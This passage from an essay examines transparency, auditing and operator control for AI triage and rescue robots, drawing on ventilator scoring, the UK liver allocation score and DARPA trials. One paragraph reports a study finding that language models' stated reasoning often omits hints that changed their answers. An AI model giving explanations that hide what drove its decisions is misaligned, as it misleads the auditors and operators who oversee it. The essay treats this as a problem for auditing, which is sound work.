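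Critics doubt that a fair process can do as much as Daniels wants. Badano (2018) reads Daniels as treating an allocation as just because it results from a fair process. *The ethical canary* reports the complaint that nobody has defined what counts as a "relevant" reason, so people carry their moral disagreement into arguments about relevance. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the four conditions to pick the right rule, because fair-minded people could call the reasons for both "most expected survivors" and "sickest first" relevant. The conditions are more useful for ruling out secret or arbitrary rules and for giving people who disagree something specific to challenge.

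### Errors and favourites

When a rule is public, outsiders can find errors that its designers missed. In April 2020 New Jersey issued a directive on who should get a ventilator if hospitals ran short. The directive used a model policy from the University of Pittsburgh that gave patients points for life expectancy and for their SOFA score, which measures how badly the organs are failing. Part of that score depends on creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to judge kidney function.

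Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya (2022), in *Sequential organ failure assessment, ventilator rationing and evolving triage guidance*, cite two studies of how such scoring affects Black patients. One, which Eneanya co-wrote, covered 113,158 patients at 27 hospitals and found that the scoring wrongly kept 9.4% of Black patients out of the top priority group. Removing creatinine from the score reduced the error. The other, of 95,549 patients, found that the scoring put 15.6% of Black patients in the second group when they belonged in the first. Both studies applied the scoring to past patients' records, so they show whom the rule would have ranked too low in a shortage.

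Douglas White and Bernard Lo, who helped write the policy, objected that their framework had four criteria and would probably reduce racial disparities. Schmidt and colleagues responded by printing the directive's scoring table, which gave points for only two criteria. Readers could check this themselves because New Jersey had published the text.

Outsiders can also find errors without seeing the rule, as the test of ChatGPT Health showed. But they need access to the system, and their tests may reveal a failure without revealing its cause. The public would not be able to test an army medical unit's triage robot as they can a consumer app.

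A public rule also makes favouritism easier to detect. From 1962 a committee in Seattle met monthly for four years to choose which one or two of a dozen patients would receive dialysis, then a new treatment. According to EMOttawa, the committee saw its task as deciding who was "worth saving" and had no formal criteria. A member could therefore have favoured a friend without breaking any rule. If a rescue authority publishes its rule, an auditor can compare it with the decision log and check whether the rule explains why, for example, the mayor's house came first. Publication helps only if someone makes this comparison, and it doesn't remove favouritism written into the rule itself, although the authority would have to defend that part of the rule in public.

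### Gaming, distress, trade secrets and accuracy

Callers who know the rule may lie to get help sooner. If dispatch software gives priority to people with trouble breathing, some callers will falsely report it, and an honest caller with a broken hip will wait longer. Farooq and Iqbal (2025) favour transparency in robots, but they acknowledge in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* that malicious users could exploit detailed explanations.

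Secrecy only partly protects a decision rule from manipulation, because what people say can shift the result whether or not they know the rule. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 13.3% of responses when the patient mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms, against 3.3% without such a remark. Secrecy also favors callers who have learned which words work, from experience or from a friend in the service. A list of trigger phrases would show a caller how to raise the estimate, but knowing that the threshold is 0.10 would not. A dispatch service therefore has a reasonable case for publishing its priorities and error rates while showing the exact phrases only to auditors. The case for withholding details is weaker for a robot that measures pulse and breathing itself, since those are harder to fake than a phone call.

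Disclosure can also distress people. *Our Certain Fate*, from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, sets out both sides: unspoken rationing may leave patients more satisfied than "harsh explicitness", but keeping the criteria from them mainly makes life easier for clinicians. In *Rationing cancer treatment*, clinicians described patients who became angry and asked whether they could still trust their doctor. One participant's department decided it had to tell patients about drugs the public service would not fund, although the participant found this painful.

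Withholding the rule can cause distress too. A patient interviewed for *'Adrift in a sea of just absolute unknowableness'*, a study of people with several long-term illnesses, said that evasive doctors leave patients anxious and wondering why they do certain things. Participants in that study found honesty easier within an established relationship, which a flood victim does not have with a rescue service. That is a good reason to disclose the rule before a disaster, when people can discuss it calmly, rather than during a rescue. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* likewise recommended that governments consult the public and publish, in advance, a framework for deciding who gets an intensive care bed if a pandemic fills them all.

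Rescue authorities should not, however, expect disclosure to make them popular. In *Transparency actually*, an experiment with 1,099 participants, de Fine Licht found that people who saw a decision process as transparent were more willing to accept its result. But that impression came largely from being told that the process was transparent, and actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. Still, the survey experiment in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* found that secrecy lowered support for international agreements whatever their content. If trust were the only aim, an authority could just claim to be open. The stronger arguments for disclosure concern reasons, authority and errors, and they would hold even if trust did not improve.

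Developers may object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. They can have a fair claim to protect source code and training data, which cost money to produce and which a competitor could copy. But the cost ratio is a public policy about how much each person's risk counts, and the rescue authority should set it. The Norwegian medical journal article *Confidential drug prices undermine trust in the system* describes how confidential discounts largely determine whether the health service funds a drug. Because the discounts are secret, economists cannot verify the decisions, nobody can appeal, and patients get no explanation. A secret threshold in a rescue robot would have much the same effect. An authority can avoid this by making disclosure of the threshold and error rates a condition of purchase.

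An authority can disclose its decision rule without making its model less accurate, because disclosure does not change the model's estimates. It can apply a published threshold to probabilities from a model that nobody fully understands, and publish how often the result is wrong. Yamin and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a hospital states its target ratio and uses a modest number of reviewed local cases to find the threshold that best achieves it. The concern that transparency would force services to use worse models, because the best ones are too complex to explain, applies only if the model itself must be interpretable. Even then, Farooq and Iqbal note that some researchers dispute this trade-off and argue that interpretable models can be about as accurate.

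Publicity could also make decisions worse by rewarding the wrong choices. Gersen and Stephenson (2014) argue in *Over-Accountability* that even a rational public with imperfect information will sometimes reward bad decisions, so holding officials accountable can make them serve the public less well. Rescue services seem vulnerable to this because the public can identify a critical casualty whom the system missed much more easily than someone who died because ambulances were responding to false alarms. A service under public scrutiny might therefore set its threshold too low. Publishing the expected harm from both errors next to the threshold would help, but probably not enough to outweigh a vivid news story about a missed casualty.

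### Disclosure without power

The remaining objection is that disclosure changes nothing if nobody has to act on it. *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022) notes a widely held view that transparency measures are less effective and shorter-lived when officials face no penalty. In *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency*, the philosopher Hanna Metzen makes a related distinction between disclosing information and either making it accessible or giving people a way to criticise it.

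Disclosure led the Pittsburgh team to improve its model ventilator policy, but it did not make New Jersey or the hospitals using the policy adopt the improvement. Researchers found the problem, and the team published a revised version in December 2020, although the university's website carried the old one until June 2021. When Schmidt and colleagues wrote their reply later that year, New Jersey's directive still contained the old scoring. Several hundred hospitals had reportedly adopted the model policy too, and it was unclear which version each was using.

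That argument supports Daniels and Sabin's enforcement condition much better than it supports secrecy, since a regulator cannot order anyone to correct an error that nobody has found. The Covid Inquiry's recommendation partly meets that condition. According to Patient Safety Learning, the government would have to review the intensive-care framework regularly during a pandemic, and evaluate and report publicly on any use of it. A rescue authority could adopt the same duty for its robots and add a deadline for correcting any error that a review finds.

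## What must be disclosed, and how can the rule be audited?

How much a rescue authority should disclose depends on who will use the information. A resident who disagrees with the priorities needs the decision rule in plain language. An operator in the middle of a flood has time for one line on a screen, and an auditor must be able to run the software. For robots in general, Farooq and Iqbal similarly propose giving designers details of models and training data, and giving end-users short, intuitive explanations. They also warn that simplifying a complex system can give people misplaced confidence in it.

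### What each audience needs

The public needs to know the rule, its weights, including how heavily a missed casualty counts relative to a false alarm, and exactly what the software predicts. A robot that predicts survival until arrival at hospital may rank people differently from one that predicts survival for a year, even if both have the same sensors and the same stated aim of saving the most lives. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this choice of target often matters more for fairness than the choice of inputs, although public descriptions tend to focus on the inputs.

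The rescue authority needs test results broken down by the conditions in which it works. Suppose a triage system is right 95% of the time in daylight and 50% of the time at night. If eight of every nine tests took place in daylight, the developer can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. That figure would mislead a mountain rescue team that mostly goes out after dark, when the system is wrong half the time.

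The operator needs a reason that takes a few seconds to read. In the flood example, the screen could show that B goes first because waiting ten minutes would cut B's chance from 0.70 to 0.40. Showing how firm each place in the order is would also help. The best order that does not start with B gives 1.50 expected survivors instead of 1.70, so B's place is fairly secure. Swapping C and A would lower expected survivors by only 0.05. A plain list of B, C, A does not show this difference, so an operator with a hunch about A would not know how small the loss from acting on it would be.

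The auditor needs the version of the model that the authority uses, the test data and the decision logs. The auditor has to be able to enter invented casualties and see how the model ranks them, so documents alone are not enough. Logs of real rescues contain faces and medical details, so the authority can't post them online, but it can give them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish the findings.

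### The levels of IEEE 7001

In 2021, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7001, a standard intended to make transparency measurable. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own five levels, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. A robot therefore gets a separate result for each group and could do well for investigators but badly for the public.

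The draft's levels for users give a good idea of how the scale works:

| Level | What the user gets | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual with the principles of operation and example scenarios | The manual explains that the robot maximises expected survivors |
| 2 | Interactive training in virtual situations | The operator practises on simulated floods |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | The operator asks why the robot went to B |
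| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | The operator asks where it would go if the water stopped rising |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the context | The screen shows more detail when two casualties are nearly tied |

An assessor can use the levels to grade an existing system, and a buyer can use them to specify a new one. A fire service's contract could require level 4 for users, which would be more precise than asking for a "transparent" robot.

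The groups fit rescue imperfectly. C, who is waiting in the water, is not a user and would presumably count as a member of the public, like people who watch the robot go past, but C has a much greater stake in the rule. The levels also measure whether people can get an explanation, not whether it is correct or whether anyone can check it. Britain's system for allocating donor livers had a published policy, regular monitoring and patient consultation, but patients still struggled to find out how it ranked them.

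### The UK liver score

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, began ranking most adults waiting for a liver by a Transplant Benefit Score. When a suitable liver becomes available and no higher-priority group needs it, software calculates the score for each eligible patient, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines the score as the patient's expected survival with that liver minus their expected survival without a transplant.

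Parts of the policy are very precise. It lists 16 characteristics of the recipient and 6 of the donor that enter the calculation. It sends about 10% of livers, at random, to a separate list for patients with less typical conditions. If two patients tie to five decimal places, the one with the lower registration number comes first. But the policy does not give the weights. In April 2025 seven patient organisations complained about this in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) and asked for peer review of the calculation. (PSC is a chronic disease of the bile ducts.)

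The list of inputs can mislead if it omits their weights. It still includes whether the patient is in hospital, but according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the organisation set that factor to zero in May 2023 for patients without cancer.

The most consequential detail was the time limit. NHS Blood and Transplant calculates both parts of the score over five years, so any life gained after that counts for nothing. Two invented patients show the effect:

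| | Expected years, next five, without transplant | Expected years, next five, with transplant | Score | Gain over a whole lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 24 years |
| Patient aged 62 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 9.5 years |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the expected figure with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups, because about 85% of patients survive the first five years. The supposed benefit of a transplant therefore barely differs between patients, and the score mostly measures who would die soonest without one. The equivalent in the flood example is a rule presented as "most expected survivors" that behaves much like "sickest first".

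A patient group had warned about the limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The developers chose five years because they lacked data for longer periods. That is understandable, but they were deciding a question of values that had little to do with data.

Outsiders later measured the consequences. A 2024 study quoted by PSC Support found that predicted benefit was higher for older patients, even some too well to meet the minimum criteria for listing, than for many younger patients with severe disease. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Differences in disease between the age groups may explain part of that gap, so the 2024 modelling study is stronger evidence about the score.

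The score also predicted longer survival without a transplant if an analyst changed the record of a patient without liver cancer to say that the patient had it, so the patient seemed to need a liver less. For most of the first three years, the scheme rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cause was two separate sets of models, built from different groups of patients. The reference patients in a technical paper by NHS Blood and Transplant illustrate the difference between the groups. The one without cancer was a 51-year-old man with a bilirubin level of 62, and the one with cancer was a 57-year-old man with a level of 22. Bilirubin builds up in the blood when the liver fails, so the man with cancer had the healthier liver in that respect. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation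 scheme*, used the score's results to argue for transparency.

The published material did little to help Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient. She discovered the score by accident, and her own liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service for an explanation, she was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, entered her details and saw how much her age mattered. The calculator helped her more than the list of inputs, and she could use it without understanding the mathematics.

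None of this proves that the scheme was worse than the one it replaced. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who helped develop it, found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years. The longer record is less clear. In the years after 2018, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. The old rule was also a statistical formula, as a reader who commented on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues pointed out, and it had regional inequalities of its own. But fewer deaths overall would not explain to a 31-year-old who asks why the score ignores most of her remaining life.

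NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022, partly to correct the problem with cancer, but kept the five-year limit. A review committee later drafted more fundamental changes, which PSC Support's *NLOS* described in September 2025. They included a simpler design, a calculator for patients and doctors, an appeals process, and an end to the use of age as an unadjusted variable. The charity noted that some changes agreed earlier had not been implemented after more than five years. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the letter criticizing the score's implausible output.

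A simpler rule for hearts changed faster once the organisation had decided to act. When the donor was 16 or older, children waited behind adults, and anyone could see that by reading the rule, without a calculator. Doctors and families still had to fight for the change, complaining that children waited five times as long as adults. As The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for adult hearts from the following week.

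### Readable models and explanations added later

A rule is readable by construction if a person can follow it from the inputs to the result. The START triage rule is an example, since anyone can check whether a casualty takes more than 30 breaths a minute. Many machine-learning models are too complex to follow this way, so developers add an explanation afterwards. A common tool, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. Another, SHAP, divides a prediction into contributions from each input.

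The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to using a second model to explain a black box in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and an operator cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin therefore wants developers to use models that people can understand for serious decisions, and argues that these are often no less accurate.

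The argument is strongest when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as age, pulse and breathing rate. It is harder to apply to raw video, because no short list of rules can find a face in the dust and measure the person's pulse. Rudin replies that researchers can build more interpretable networks for images too, but an interpretable network for this task would still have to match the accuracy of the best opaque one.

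The philosopher Alex John London makes a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and London thinks careful testing of accuracy should often matter more than an explanation. This is persuasive for measuring a pulse, where tests can show whether the number is right, but much less so for the moral choice between B and C.

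A rescue system can combine an opaque model for the estimates with a few lines of readable arithmetic for the ranking. Farooq and Iqbal recommend hybrids of this kind, with rule-based components for the ethically critical decisions. The reason shown on the operator's screen would then come directly from the calculation that produced the ranking.

An auditor has to test what a rule does as well as read it, even when the rule is easy to read. The liver score uses regression models, which are among the most readable kinds, and an expert could inspect each coefficient. Yet the absurd result for cancer appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both sets of models.

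Language models can give a fluent reason for any ranking, but that reason may omit what influenced the ranking. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models' stated reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Much stronger models have replaced both, so the percentages are out of date. However, the 2026 finding that models' reported costs differ from the costs implied by their decisions suggests that the problem persists.

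In the triage tests by Yamin and colleagues, the stronger models' decisions came closer to the best that their own probability estimates allowed. This shows consistency between two of a model's answers, but it is little evidence that the model's stated reasons are the real ones. If a language model writes that a casualty is urgent because of pale skin, an auditor can change the skin colour in the input and see whether the urgency changes. If it stays the same, pale skin probably wasn't the reason for the ranking.

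### The steps of an audit

Changing one fact at a time is also a good way to start an audit of the whole system. The auditor enters pairs of casualties who are identical except for one trait, such as age or sex, and compares their places in the rescue order. Suppose that 100 pairs differ only in sex, and that the system ranks the two casualties differently in 10 of them, placing the woman later in 9. If each of those 10 differences were equally likely to favor either sex, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

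A difference within a pair can be legitimate. Age affects survival, for example, so the auditor has to check whether the published rule justifies the size of the difference. Equal treatment within pairs can also be misleading. The ventilator scoring ranked some Black patients too low because it used creatinine. A test that changed only the patient's recorded race would have missed this, because the creatinine value would have stayed the same.

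The auditor therefore compares error rates between groups as well. This requires establishing each casualty's true condition, usually from later hospital diagnoses. For each group, the auditor calculates the share of critical casualties whom the system under-triaged and the share of the others whom it over-triaged. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because, if most casualties are lightly injured, a system can classify nearly all casualties correctly and still miss many of the critical ones.

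The auditor next replays past incidents, feeding recorded sensor data or patient records into the system and comparing the order it produces with what rescuers did and what happened to the casualties. Allen and colleagues did something similar before the liver scheme began, when they simulated allocation for patients whose records had not been used to build the models. The usefulness of a replay depends on what people ask about its results. Narayanan and colleagues think that, in retrospect, the liver simulations already contained clear signs that the score would not do what its designers intended.

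Old records can also mislead, because they show what happened to people after treatment. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients did do well in the data, but because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A rescue robot could similarly learn to rate the worst casualties as low-risk from incidents in which medics reached them first and saved them.

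The auditor should also check whether the system followed its own published rule. The liver scheme, for example, did. Its policy sends livers to the two lists at random, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. In the first ninety months, excluding an early pandemic period and livers offered only to children's centres, the software sent 4,419 of 4,910 livers to one list and 491 to the other, matching the published split. An auditor can check a robot in the same way, using the rescue authority's decision log. If the system relies on a language model, the method used by Yamin and colleagues can recover the cost ratio behind its decisions without access to its internal workings. The auditor can then compare that ratio with the published one.

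Finally, the auditor repeats the tests after every update, including updates that seem unrelated. On 11 September 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new schemes for kidneys and pancreases. At the same time, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme that altered how many patients appeared on the list for an offer, and it removed the change eight days later. Running a fixed set of invented patients through the software before and after the update could have revealed the change before it affected anyone. A fire service could keep a similar set of test casualties and refuse any new version that ranks them differently without an explanation.

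### Skin tone and pulse measured by camera

The Texas robots read a pulse from changes in skin colour, a method called remote photoplethysmography. Melanin absorbs some of the light the camera needs, so the signal is weaker on darker skin, while movement, shadows and camera noise stay the same.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Skin Tone and Gender on Non-Contact Photoplethysmography Measurements* (Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan, 2020) combined three datasets totalling 73 people and more than 400 videos. Average performance dropped significantly for the darkest skin type. The size of the drop depended on the method, which suggests that developers can reduce it.

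More recent results support this. Liao, Di Achille and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life*, tested a system that measures pulse through a phone's front camera. In 205 participants, the average error was below 10% for light, medium and dark skin, and no group's error exceeded the others' by more than a margin set for the comparison. At a pulse of 120, a 10% error is 12 beats per minute. That could matter near a threshold, but the reading would still distinguish a racing heart from a resting one.

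These figures do not show that a rescue robot would work equally well across skin tones. A phone is close to the face of a healthy person looking at it, while RoboScout's dogs filmed from at least two metres away, and a real casualty may be covered in dust or blood. DARPA's five scoring measures for the runs with medics included no comparison by skin tone. An authority that wants to use such a robot needs its own test, at the distances and in the light it expects.

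Three details of that test can change its result. The auditor needs people with fast and slow pulses as well as normal ones, because software that reported 70 for everybody would look accurate on people at rest. The organisers in Texas solved this by using athletes. The auditor also has to count missing readings. If the software gives no pulse for a fifth of dark-skinned casualties and the analysis leaves them out, the average error may look equal across skin tones even though the software serves dark-skinned people worse. Lastly, the auditor should check how errors affect the ranking. A wrong or missing reading may do little harm if breathing and alertness determine the category, but a great deal if the software treats a missing pulse as a sign of death.

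### How many casualties a fair test needs

In a hypothetical audit, a robot misses 12 of 120 critical casualties with lighter skin (10%) and 16 of 80 with darker skin (20%). The doubled miss rate would be alarming if it reflected a real difference in the system.

To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor first assumes that the system works equally well for both groups. The best estimate of the common miss rate is then 28 of 200, or 14%. The gap, divided by the amount by which it would typically vary by chance, is

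z = (0.20 − 0.10) / √(0.14 × 0.86 × (1/120 + 1/80)) ≈ 2.0.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 5% of such trials, which is the usual limit for statistical significance, so this result only just qualifies. With one fewer miss in the second group, z would fall to about 1.8 and the result would no longer be significant. The auditor has probably compared other traits too, and testing twenty would produce, on average, about one "significant" gap even in a perfectly fair system. Choosing the main comparisons before seeing the data helps with this problem.

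A smaller trial would provide weaker evidence. With 3 misses among 30 casualties and 4 among 20, the rates are still 10% and 20%, but z is only 1.0, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. The developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant difference between groups, but that would give a dark-skinned casualty almost no information. Even if a system misses none of 20 critical casualties, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

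To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 10% and 20%, the auditor would need about 200 critical casualties in each group. The tornado scenario in Texas had only a few dozen casualties, and many of them were not critical. Casualties at one scene also share light and weather, so 50 people from a single exercise provide less information than 50 from many exercises.

Showing that a system is acceptable is harder than catching a bad one. The authority has to decide how large a gap in miss rates it would tolerate, as the phone study did, and then show that the real gap is smaller. Suppose the limit is five percentage points and both groups truly have a miss rate of 10%. The trial would need roughly 450 critical casualties in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate for darker-skinned casualties is less than five points higher than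 for the other group.

No single fire service will collect that many. Several could pool their logs, and a developer could test new software on recordings from all of them. In the meantime, the authority should publish the range of gaps that fits its data. In the invented audit, that range is about zero to 20 percentage points, so the robot might treat both groups equally, or it might miss an extra one in five of the critical casualties with darker skin.

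## How can an operator review or change a priority while the rescue is under way?

An auditor can spend weeks replaying old incidents. An operator has to judge a priority order in seconds, and the casualties may be getting worse in the meantime. Designers have five main ways to give the operator control, which differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing:

| Design | If the operator is silent | If the radio link fails | Time it costs |
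|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | The robot waits | The robot waits until the link returns | One review per action |
| Veto window | The robot proceeds when the window closes | It proceeds, unless the window requires a working link | Up to the length of the window per action |
| Review of flagged cases only | Other cases proceed, and flagged ones follow a preset default | The same default applies | One review per flagged case |
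| Constraints set before the mission | The robot continues within its limits | The robot continues within its limits | None during the rescue |
| Stop command | The robot continues | The command can't arrive, so the robot needs a built-in response | None until someone uses it, then all the time the robot stands still |

A rescue authority can combine different forms of human control, for example by setting constraints for the whole mission, flagging a few cases for review and keeping a stop command for emergencies.

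### What each design costs in the flood

Suppose that each person's chance of survival in the flood example falls at a steady rate between one time in the table and the next, and that A's keeps falling at the same rate after 30 minutes. If the rescue order is B, C, A, delaying the whole schedule by one minute lowers B's chance by 0.03, C's by 0.01 and A's by 0.005, which reduces the expected number of survivors by 0.045.

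If the operator takes a minute to approve each trip while the robot stands idle, B waits one extra minute, C two and A three, which lowers their chances by a total of 0.065. The system can reduce this loss to 0.045 by requesting approval for the next trip during the current one. If the operator doesn't answer for ten minutes, B's chance drops to 0.40.

Requiring human approval suits weapons better than rescue. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that in October 2026 DARPA tested four ground vehicles at Fort Knox that moved and detected targets autonomously but could not fire until a human approved. Under that rule, nobody gets shot if the human doesn't respond, but a rescue operator who doesn't respond leaves B in the water. A rescue authority could still divide the work the same way, requiring approval for the choice of casualty but not for the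 driving.

A veto window limits the harm if the operator doesn't respond. B loses 0.015 with a 30-second window, or nothing if the robot starts driving while the window is open. But silence can mean agreement, distraction or a dead radio. Designers can rule out a dead radio by starting the countdown only when the operator's device confirms that the message has appeared on the screen.

Constraints set in advance apply even when operators have no contact with the robots. In the Triage Challenge, DARPA set boundaries, speed limits and minimum distances from casualties for the robots. For drones, the minimum distance ranged from one to ten metres, depending on their weight. A rescue authority could add limits on priorities, such as never classifying someone as dead without a human check. But people set these limits before they know the scene, and a casualty just outside the boundary gets no help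 until someone moves the boundary.

The stop command is mainly a safety device. DARPA let safety officers stop a robot, but only the human supervisor could authorise a restart. This arrangement makes sense when a robot might hit someone, but stopping is a poor way to change a priority, because halting a robot on its way to B delays help for B without getting it to C any sooner. An operator who disagrees with the rescue order needs a command that sends the robot to someone else.

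### Forty-four seconds per casualty

According to TecnoAndroid, each semi-final scenario in Texas had 34 casualties and lasted 25 minutes. A single operator who reviewed every casualty would have about 44 seconds for each. If the system assessed everyone twice, the operator would have about 22 seconds to review each assessment.

These figures apply only if the operator does nothing else. If the same person also steered by hand for almost 40% of the run, as RoboScout's crew did, about 900 seconds would remain for review. That is 26 seconds per casualty, or 13 seconds per assessment if each casualty has two. DARPA allowed a crew of up to six, so a team could split the work, but a small fire service may not have six people to spare.

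Casualties also don't arrive at even intervals. If a drone finds ten people in the first minute and each review takes 30 seconds, the operator finishes the tenth after about five minutes, which is the longest someone with severe bleeding can wait for treatment under DARPA's definitions.

To check a rescue order, an operator has to compare casualties with one another as well as check each one. With 34 casualties there are 561 possible pairs (34 × 33 / 2), so an operator who compared them all would have less than three seconds for each. Comparing only neighbours in the list leaves 33 pairs, which is still too many to compare carefully.

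The operator therefore has to choose which cases to review. Suppose a careful review takes 90 seconds and the operator can use half of the 25 minutes for reviews. That is enough time for eight cases, about a quarter of the total. If the software flags 20, the operator still can't review them all. Some of the work could happen before rescuers arrive, since Tucker describes a future in which medics study the robots' findings in the ambulance.

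### Which cases to flag

A review is worth its delay if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Let *q* be the chance that the operator finds and corrects an error, *G* the gain in expected survivors from the correction, and *D* the loss from the delay. The system should hold an action for review when

*q* × *G* > *D*.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that reviewing the robot's first trip would lead to a correction worth 0.20. The expected gain is 0.02, less than the 0.045 lost by delaying a minute, so the robot should leave at once. If the operator can do the same review while the robot is busy with another casualty, *D* is close to zero and the review is worthwhile. A rescue authority can only estimate *q*, using past decision logs.

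Near ties are good candidates for review because a small error can reverse them. In the flood, swapping C and A barely changes the total, but it halves C's chance. A system that looked only at the total would treat the swap as minor. Systems should flag near ties in which a swap would greatly reduce at least one person's chance. The operator should still decide quickly, because when the evidence barely separates two people, studying it for longer will rarely help.

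An uncertain estimate should be flagged when the uncertainty could change the rescue order. C goes before A as long as A's chance at 30 minutes is above 0.75. If the software estimates that chance at between 0.70 and 0.90, the order should be flagged because the range includes values that would reverse it. The operator has no reason to review a range of 0.78 to 0.82, since C goes first at every value in it.

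When sensors disagree, one of the readings may be wrong. RoboScout's dogs carry several cameras, a radar and a microphone. If the 3D camera detects no breathing but the microphone picks up a groan, averaging the two readings would be a bad idea, but a person could resolve the conflict by looking at the video.

The last group is decisions with large or irreversible consequences, such as classifying someone as dead, leaving a person off the first evacuation vehicle or sending a firefighter into a burning room. The software should flag these even when its confidence score is fairly high, because an error, though rare, would do serious harm.

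In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) tested a form of flagging in a simulated office fire. The 72 participants, recruited from a Dutch university and personal contacts, each supervised two versions of a firefighting robot. For certain decisions, such as whether to send firefighters in for a badly injured victim, a formula predicted how morally sensitive people would find the choice, on a scale from 0 to 6. Verhagen built the formula from 54 people's ratings, using features that Rotterdam firefighters considered important. If the predicted score was above a threshold, the robot passed the decision to the participant. Otherwise the robot decided, though the participant could take the decision back.

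The cautious version of the robot would ask the operator about any decision whose moral sensitivity scored above 3.5, and the bolder version would ask only above 5.0. Early in a fire, the robot might have to choose between searching for victims and fighting the fire without knowing how many people were inside or where the fire had started. This decision scores about 4.8, so the cautious robot would ask and the bolder one would decide for itself. With a known victim, the score rises above 5 and both would ask. But the formula gives almost the same score for several victims as for one, so the score is a poor measure of how many lives are at stake.

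The cautious robot passed 71% of decisions to the participants, and the bolder one passed 19%. Participants had more moral trust in the cautious robot and less often overrode its choices of who should decide. It also scored slightly higher on a combined measure of human control, with 51% to the bolder robot's 47%. However, only 53% of participants noticed that the two robots differed.

An earlier survey had found that people become uncomfortable with a machine making a decision once the decision's sensitivity reaches about 4.2. When the bolder robot kept decisions at or above that level, participants took back only 27% of them. In interviews, participants mostly said they hadn't intervened because they trusted the robot, so some of them did agree with its decisions. But many hadn't noticed a large difference in how often the robots consulted them, so the end of a veto window shouldn't be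 treated as consent. The study can't show whether flagging saves more people, because most participants rescued every victim with either robot.

Flagging also fails when the software assigns a wrong priority with high confidence, because nothing about the case looks unusual enough to flag. A rescue authority can partly correct for this by adding a few randomly chosen unflagged cases to the operator's queue. If the operator can review eight cases, six flagged and two random would be a reasonable split.

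### When the link fails

Verhagen's robots have *variable autonomy*, also called adjustable autonomy, in which the division of control between human and robot changes during a task. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers on the subject in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*. The main questions are who starts a change in autonomy, why and when. The review found almost no qualitative evidence about how people experience such robots, and few if any studies connecting variable autonomy with responsibility.

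The review gives the example of a disaster robot that an operator steers while the connection is good, and that becomes more autonomous when the connection weakens. This keeps the rescue going, but the robot has the most authority when nobody can correct it. DARPA instead recommended that small drones inside buildings land where they are if they lose contact, because flying back to the launch point, as drones normally do, could easily end in a crash indoors. A drone that had landed on the course could not take off again during that run, so any casualties it had not yet reached had to wait for another robot or a medic.

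Which response is right depends on the stage of the rescue. If a robot loses radio contact while carrying B through floodwater, it should keep going until B is safe. An authority could then let it continue with the last confirmed order for a limited time, under the constraints set beforehand. When contact returns, the operator first needs to see what the robot did and which priorities changed in the meantime.

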